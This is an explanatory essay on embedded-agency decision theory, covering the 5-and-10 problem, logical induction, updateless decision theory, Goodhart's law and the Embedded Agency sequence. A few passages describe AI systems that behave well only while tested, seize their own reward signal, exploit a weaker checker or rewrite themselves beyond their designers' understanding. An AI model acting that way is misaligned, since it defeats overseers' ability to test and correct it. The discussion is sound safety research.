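An agent that always takes 5 gets a utility of 0.005 + 0.100 = 0.105 if its market predicts this. One that always takes 10 gets 0.010. But the market can't predict on which days the agent will explore, so its price is the same whichever action the agent explores. Suppose the agent takes 5 on 99% of days. It gets 0.005 + 0.099 = 0.104 on an ordinary day and 0.010 + 0.099 = 0.109 on a day when it explores. It concludes that 10 is better by 0.005 and switches to 10. As the market adjusts, the price of "the agent takes 5" falls to about 0.01, and the agent's utility falls to about 0.011. If it explores by taking 5, it now gets 0.006, which is again 0.005 less, so it stays at 10.

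The agent follows evidential decision theory, evaluating an action by what one should expect on learning that the agent takes it. An agent following causal decision theory would evaluate an action by its effects, and would choose 10 here because the prediction is already fixed. Exploration removes the link between action and prediction from the agent's evidence, so the evidential rule gives the causal answer.

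The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent who tries to imitate the agent. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent starts out cooperating. When exploration makes it defect, the opponent hasn't foreseen this and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3 and learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect defection, and both end up with 1. If the agent then explores cooperation, it gets 0, so it has no reason to go back. *Math for AI safety* suggests logical induction for games between programs that can read each other's code, as a way to estimate whether the opponent will cooperate before a proof is available. In Garrabrant's example, both players end up predicting each other well and still defect, so accurate estimates are not enough for cooperation.

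### Learning about actions not taken

The commenter cousin_it noted that agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will stop, don't need forced exploration. This suggested that the first obstacle came from the approximation rather than the ideal theory. Eisenstat agreed that proofs can solve the toy problem. Suppose the market must obey the rules of propositional logic every day and price proved sentences at $1. Since utility is A/10 by definition, "if the agent takes 10, utility is 1" has a very short proof. The price of "the agent takes 10 and utility is not 1" is then zero. As long as "the agent takes 10" has a positive price, the expected utility of taking 10 must be 1, and no trader can hold it at 0.

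But the toy problem stands for decisions in which the agent can't prove in time what an action would lead to and has to generalize from experience. Eisenstat's repair doesn't help with these decisions, which he thought would require new ideas.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use promised rewards instead of prices. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward for taking it. The agent must keep testing hypotheses that promise more than it expects to get, and follow those that deliver what they promise. If it expects 0.5 from taking 5, it must test a hypothesis that promises 0.9 for taking 10, and it then receives at least that much. A pessimistic hypothesis about 10 can't prevent the test, however much support it had at the start. This removes the first obstacle in its simple form, though the tests can still be fatal. In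 the Newcomb case, the result depends on whether the predictor foresees the test. Testing 5 yields a reward of about 0.005 if the test is a surprise and 0.105 if it is fully expected.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a learning-theoretic approach to these questions, argued in a 2019 exchange with Demski that agents should be judged by how much worse they do than the best policy over a long sequence of decisions. She thought a one-off puzzle with no history of training might be a poor starting point or make no sense at all. For games between agents that can read each other's code, she preferred studying a population of learners to studying agents that try to prove theorems about each other.

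Demski agreed that repetition solves many of the puzzles but not all. If the Newcomb predictor expects the agent to repeat its last action, taking 5 gives up 0.005 now but gains 0.100 at the next meeting, so a patient agent takes 5. An agent that values the next meeting at less than a twentieth of the present one takes 10, even though it would commit to taking 5 next time if the predictor could see the commitment.

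Kosoy's approach led to infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent need not put a probability on every possibility and instead rates each policy by the worst result the agent's hypotheses allow. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version for simple decisions and tests it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the other. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. However, it started with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and had nothing to learn, so the experiment does not address Garrabrant's first obstacle.

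In another of their experiments, which is more directly relevant, the agent chose between two options. One usually gave a higher reward, but in "risky" worlds it could also give a reward of −1000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, against 65% for an ordinary Bayesian agent that put the risk at 1%. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss relative to the best policy was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better option, so it never learned that the option was safe.

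*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) returns to the evidential rule. Its agents predict an action's consequences by conditioning on taking it, so they can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. This avoids the need to define what would have happened if a deterministic program had given a different output, which still has no precise definition. But the agents still need sound predictions about actions they rarely take, and conditioning alone did not provide them in the 5-and-10 problem.

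### A bit that the agent already knows

The second obstacle remains even if the predictor foresees every exploration. It is a version of counterfactual mugging. As *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes that problem, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100, but only to someone who would have paid the $10 after heads. Planning to pay gains $45 on average, but someone who has already seen heads just loses $10 by paying.

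In Garrabrant's version a random bit b takes the place of the coin. The agent knows b. The predictor is a second, much more powerful inductor Q that learns b only much later, but knows what the agent would do for either value. Utility is

U = (A + b · 100 · Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000

The large reward is available only when b is 1, and it depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0.

| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
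|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 5 if b = 0, 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take 10 if b = 0, 5 if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that knows b takes 10 in both cases. When b is 1, its action can't change what it would have done at b = 0, so 10 is better by 0.005. When b is 0, the formula multiplies the large reward by zero, and 10 is again better by 0.005. The agent averages 0.010.

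An agent that had not yet learned b would do better. Because Q predicts its exploration, the agent would find that taking 5 brings 0.055 on average and taking 10 only 0.010. (The post states that this agent converges to 10, but its own argument implies 5.) Learning b therefore leaves the agent 0.045 worse off on average.

Garrabrant cared about this case because it breaks reflective stability, the property of not wanting to replace one's own decision rule. Before b arrives, the agent can foresee that it will take 10 either way, and it would rather commit to taking 5 when b is 0. If it can rewrite itself, it will, and then its designers can learn little about its behavior by studying its original rule. Garrabrant also thought the situation was common. People who refuse to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide can more easily keep a secret when they have one, and poker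 players face the same problem with every hand.

### No prior to return to

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, solves the problem for an ordinary Bayesian agent. The agent goes back to its prior p, the probabilities it had before any observation, and chooses a whole policy π, which assigns an action to every possible observation:

π* = the policy π that maximizes Eₚ(u | the agent follows π)

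In the example, this selects the third row of the table. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on its outward behavior. For any policy that involves rewriting the agent, another policy produces the same behavior without the rewriting and so has the same utility. They don't find this result very satisfying, because the agent decides everything in one huge computation and never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

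Dai's first version chooses each action separately, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press will be red with probability 0.7, pressing red has an expected value of $3.50 and pressing green $3.00, so it presses red.

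A logical inductor can't use either version unmodified, because it doesn't form its beliefs by updating a prior on observations. Its prices change because it computes for longer and includes more traders. Its earliest prices are also almost arbitrary. If it happens to price "b is 1" at 0.99 on day 1, a policy based on that price will serve the agent badly however much it learns later.

Garrabrant had already tried to supply a prior in *Universal inductors*, which recasts logical induction as a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this does not work. The resulting agent can set aside what it knows about which logical theory is true, but not the results of computations, which it also needs to set aside.

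Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses one inductor at two stages. A short run chooses a policy, and the policy determines how to use the results of a longer run. If the short run stops before b is known, it can choose the third row. The short run must last long enough for its prices to be useful, but stop before it computes what it was supposed to ignore. Demski did not expect the method to yield the kind of insight that a real solution would.

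A later variant, UDT1.01, lets the early self answer questions from the later one and gives it time to think in proportion to the question's length. Suppose Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin and asks for money if the digit is even. If Omega uses the trillionth digit, the early self has too little time to compute it, so it considers even and odd equally likely and pays. If Omega uses the third digit, the early self has time to work out that it is 4, which is even, and refuses to pay.

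Ordinary logical inductors can't answer such questions one at a time, because traders can react to the price of any sentence and so all the prices depend on each other. The proposed fix lets traders look only at the prices of sentences no longer than the one they are betting on, so each price depends on finitely many others. But this restriction also rules out some trades that would correct inconsistent beliefs, and prices for extremely long sentences may remain useless.

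Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues describe, treats the inductor's next list of prices as an observation. Today's price for a sentence must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, so if tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 0.80 or 0.40, today's must be 0.60. Every change in price is then a Bayesian update, and the agent has a prior to go back to. But the conditions are too weak because they allow an inductor to be certain that its prices will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that stronger conditions would support a version of UDT that would not choose to modify itself, and the working note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* attempts such a result with errors that vanish on average over time.

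Even with a proper prior, an updateless agent would still act on that prior's mistakes. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski considers a machine that gives even odds to two hypotheses, that humans value puppies or that they value rainbows, and will soon learn which is right. Under each hypothesis, the value of an outcome also depends on what the machine would have done if the other hypothesis had been true. Always making rainbows then has an expected value of 100, while making whatever humans turn out to want has 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

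Demski's remedy treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. Each is guaranteed what it would get from an agent that updates in the normal way, and the machine chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains above that level. This rules out always making rainbows, which would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing. But if two hypotheses rank the policies in exactly opposite order, neither can gain without the other losing, so the product is never above zero. The machine then has no reason to prefer any policy, even one that would benefit every other hypothesis.

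## From the forum's open problems to Embedded Agency

An updateless agent needs an early self that can decide for its later selves. On 27 October 2017, in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant explained why this is hard. In the standard models, the agent knows all of logic from the start and only makes observations afterwards, so its first self is as capable as any later one. The first self can write out its whole policy as a table, and later selves can look up what to do. No such table is enough for an agent that keeps learning mathematics, so its early self has to choose a complicated program that will be more capable than the self that chose it.

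A person who builds a machine more intelligent than its builder is in the same position. Garrabrant called the common problem robust delegation (originally "subagent alignment"). A limited agent starts out in control because it designs the more powerful one, and then has to keep that control. The post grouped a puzzle from decision theory with the problem of getting machines to pursue human goals. It proves nothing, though, and a method that works for one case may not work for the other.

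*Goodhart Taxonomy*, which Garrabrant posted on 30 December 2017, lists ways in which delegation can fail. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what it used to track once people start steering by it. Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms and illustrated them with height as a measure of basketball ability:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also selects for error. The best player is not the tallest. If ability and measurement error are independent and normally distributed around 0 with equal spread, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected ability of only 2.
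- **Extremal:** the relation breaks down at extreme values. The tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** changing the measure does not change the goal. Someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller makes this mistake.
- **Adversarial:** other agents exploit the measure. Aspiring players might lie about their height.

For regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant still recommended choosing the option with the highest score but expecting less from it. He offered almost no remedy against intelligent adversaries. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial class is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional class hardly seems to be what Goodhart's original law was about.

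A third post, *Robustness to Scale* (21 February 2018), considers what happens to a design when the system's abilities change. A design might depend on the system not being too powerful, on it being powerful enough, or on two of its parts being equally strong. For example, if one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A commenter doubted that the last case was as fundamental as the other two, since parts trained in the same way need not differ much in power. Garrabrant expected large differences to appear quickly because he thought AI was still near the start of its growth curve. He conceded, though, that people might have to rely on fragile systems and take care not to push them too far.

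### A wider forum

By then Garrabrant was posting on Less Wrong as well as on the old forum. The beta version of the forum's replacement opened in July 2018. According to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, the old site was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to join. It also served only one approach to alignment, and the organizers wanted researchers with different approaches to talk to each other.

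In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) reported the forum's full launch on 29 October. The team behind Less Wrong moved the old posts over and redirected their old links. New posts also appeared on Less Wrong, where anyone could comment. The forum began publishing introductory sequences for newcomers, and the first part of *Embedded Agency* came out on launch day. The last part followed on 8 November, and a full-text version came out a week later.

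### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) begins with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons and tries to get the best result. He is outside the game and larger than it, so he can in principle hold all of it in his head, and he never has to think about himself.

The exact version of Alexei is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI considers every environment ν that a program can generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the policy π with the highest value of

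Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all ν

Here K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward from following π in ν. The formula treats the policy as separate from the environment, and nothing that happens in an environment can change it. AIXI is also uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of them contains an agent like AIXI.

Emmy lives inside the world she acts on, which causes four kinds of difficulty. She isn't given a function from her actions to their results, which is the problem of decision theory. She is smaller than the world, so she needs embedded world-models that leave most of it out. She can change herself or build successors, which calls for robust delegation. And her parts may work against each other, which is the problem of subsystem alignment.

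### The 5-and-10 problem with proofs

The agent in Garrabrant's 2017 post kept taking 5 because a rich trader held a false belief that was never tested. Demski and Garrabrant use an older version of the problem, without a market, in which the agent makes the wrong choice through valid reasoning.

Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it receives, so U = A. The agent knows its own program and the world's. It searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y" in which x is greater than y. It takes 5 if it finds one and 10 otherwise.

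The trouble comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about systems such as PA. If PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent, given enough time, finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes 5.
3. It receives 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take 10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true as well.
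5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the two programs, so PA can carry it out.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

PA proves both "if A = 10 then U = 0" and "if A = 10 then U = 10". Both sentences are true, and they do not conflict, because A is 5. The mistake is using the first to predict what *would* happen if the agent took 10. That sentence is true because the agent chose 5, and it would have been false if the agent had taken 10.

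One repair is to make the agent act on the shortest proof it finds. In this simple world the proof that 10 yields 10 is very short, so the agent does well. But if the world's program is made more complicated without changing what it does, the proofs that lead to the right choice get longer, while the misleading ones hardly do. Adding uncertainty does not help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can go through the same argument within that 95%. In another example, an agent always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects disaster on the right, and this expectation may be its whole reason for going left.

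The right answer is obvious to whoever writes down the problem, because they have already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can imagine putting a different agent in its place. Emmy can't start from that separation. Demski and Garrabrant concede that there may be no uniquely correct answer to what would have happened, but they still see a puzzle, since people somehow manage to choose the ten dollars.

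### Models, successors and parts

An agent's hypotheses about the world can all be wrong if the world is larger than the agent. Bayesian theory usually assumes "realizability", meaning that the agent gave the true hypothesis some probability from the start. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40%. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for either side is ordinary, and the agent then favors a false hypothesis by about 4 × 10^17 to 1. Later the lead will reverse and the agent will become just as certain of the other hypothesis, and it will keep switching between the two forever.

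The agent's predictions are still guaranteed never to be much worse in total than those of any hypothesis it considers, when each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a hypothesis started with a probability of 1/1,024, the agent falls behind it by at most 10 bits. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this guarantee covers only predictions. Known results about how well AIXI *acts* assume realizability.

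In robust delegation, the early self faces an enormous number of choices. With ten yes-or-no observations and two actions, a policy specifies an action for each of 1,024 possible combinations of observations, so there are about 10^308 policies. The early self needs a reason to trust the later one without being able to predict what it will do.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a 2015 proposal for protecting against Goodhart's law, draws a plan at random from the top-scoring part of a trusted collection of plans instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. If scores in the collection are too high by 0.1 on average, the score of a plan drawn from the top tenth is too high by at most 1 on average, even if all the error is in that tenth. For the top hundredth, the limit is 10. The designer can therefore choose how much risk to accept. However, narrowing the selection seems to improve performance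 until the quantilizer fails, perhaps suddenly, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

Subsystem alignment deals with dangers that arise inside the agent. A search for programs that do well at some task may find one that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well only while someone is testing it. To show how little testing can settle, Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that must never print 0 and has printed only 1s so far. Among programs of length L, the longest delay before a first 0 grows faster than any computable function of L. For example, a program that prints 1 until step 3↑³3 and then prints 0 fits in a few lines, and a trillion correct outputs would not distinguish it from a safe one. This worst case rules out certainty from observation alone, but it reveals little about what people could establish if they could also read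 the program.

### What became of the forum's problems

In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the first part of the sequence, Garrabrant called it a "refactoring" of MIRI's earlier agenda. The problems were mostly the same, but he now presented them as parts of one mystery rather than as a list of things worth knowing.

| On the forum | Where it went | New presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for unproved sentences | Embedded world-models | Probability as a pair of scales, logic as a growing tree |
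| An agent that never learns that 10 is better | Decision theory | The proof-based agent |
| Exploration that a predictor can't foresee | Decision theory | A would-be security guard who considers stealing |
| A bit that the agent already knows | Decision theory | A card game |
| No prior to return to | Robust delegation | A small early self that chooses for a larger later one |

The card game is a clear improvement on Garrabrant's problem with the bit b, because it has the same structure and a reader can check it without knowing what a logical inductor is. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob knows that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 and she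 always loses 25 cents. She should therefore commit to hiding her cards, even though she'll want to show the card whenever it is low.

The security guard example is a less successful translation. Stealing once on impulse might benefit the applicant if the interviewer can't foresee it, while being the kind of person who steals would lose them the job. This conveys the idea, but the reader has to accept the payoffs without being able to check them. The 2017 post stated the rule and the utilities explicitly, so anyone could calculate how much utility the agent loses by exploring.

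Embedded Agency leaves out the most detail on logical induction. It calls logical induction an early attempt and covers it in a few sentences, without defining a trader or the criterion, so a reader can't tell which errors the criterion forbids. The sequence also makes other claims without the conditions that would make them testable. For instance, Demski and Garrabrant write that non-Bayesian agents "tend to get into wars with their future selves", but do not define such a war or say how often it happens.

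In return, the reader learns why these problems belong together, which was hard to see from the separate posts. The sequence also covers much that the posts on logical uncertainty left out, such as models at the level of tables and chairs, and agents that seize control of their own reward signal. One reviewer on the forum called it the friendliest explanation of MIRI's research agenda yet, and another said they felt they understood MIRI's research for the first time.

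### Why work on such puzzles

The obvious objection is that nobody builds agents that search for proofs about themselves. In 2016, a reviewer for Open Philanthropy interpreted MIRI as assuming that whatever prevents a proof would also obstruct a practical reasoner. MIRI said this was not quite its view.

In *Embedded Curiosities*, the closing part of the sequence, Garrabrant accepts part of the objection. He does not expect future systems to be written in second-order logic or to fail because they are "too Bayesian", and he does not directly link most of the puzzles to particular failures. He claims that the basic concepts people use to think about agency are wrong because they stop working once the agent is part of the world. Developers who still rely on these concepts when building powerful systems would be in a bad position. He presents the problems as matters of curiosity because someone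 trying to find where they are confused is more likely to recheck assumptions than someone who needs a usable result soon.

MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* pointed readers to an analogy by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about people who want to reach the Moon but have neither calculus nor celestial mechanics. In the analogy, they would do well to study idealized orbits that no rocket will follow. This explains why such work could be useful, but it assumes that alignment is missing an equally important theory, which is the point in dispute. Garrabrant notes that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search. Capable agents can therefore arise without such a theory. The remaining argument for the theory is that people would need it to be confident in what these agents will do, and the sequence argues for this only in outline.

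Garrabrant also compared the work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. He thought the work was more likely to help if there was a lot of time left. He declined to give a figure when asked what share of the whole problem it represented.

### What followed

A lightly rewritten paper version appeared in February 2019, and Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised all versions in August 2020. Subsystem alignment had the most direct successor, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others. MIRI described that paper as a core resource on alignment. Garrabrant later developed Cartesian frames, which describe the ways of dividing a world into agent and environment, and finite factored sets, a framework for inferring the order of events in time.

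MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic about technical work in general. In 2024 a commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quoted a footnote about Soares and Yudkowsky's views. According to the footnote, they believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should instead enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the enhanced humans.

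Formal work on embedded agents continued elsewhere. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined the most direct way to turn a dualistic agent like Alexei into an embedded one like Emmy. Their "joint AIXI" uses a single universal distribution to predict the whole history, including the agent's own actions. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

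The test environment repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's distribution never fully learns this rule. It repeatedly gives the correct answer a probability at least a fixed amount below 1, so the probability of the whole correct record shrinks to 0. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities sum to 1 solves the problem for every deterministic environment. The failure also depends on an adversary choosing the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in practice.

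They prefer a version of AIXI based on reflective oracles, which Demski and Garrabrant also discuss. Such an oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to print 1, and then does the opposite of the answer. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither answer is wrong. Agents with this oracle can include each other among their hypotheses, which restores realizability. A program can approximate the oracle in the limit, but the agents still have unlimited computing power, a limitation that Wyeth and Hutter call serious.

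*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the same construction and cites Demski and Garrabrant for the shift to embedded agency. Each of its agents considers whole universes that include the agent itself. Simpler universes get more weight, so an agent expects others to resemble it. If the shortest programs for the agent and its environment are each 1,000 bits long, but a single 1,100-bit program generates both, the agent and environment share about 900 bits of information. The prior then makes that universe roughly 2^900 times as probable as it would be if the two were independent.

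Meulemans, Nasser and their co-authors proved that such agents come close to an equilibrium in which each plays a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The proof requires each agent's hypotheses to include the true universe, and they used reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition. They also note that an ideal agent of this kind would learn nothing from further reasoning, because its predictions already take account of everything its observations imply. The theory therefore describes how an agent can include itself in its model of the world, but not what it should believe about a computation it has not had time to run.
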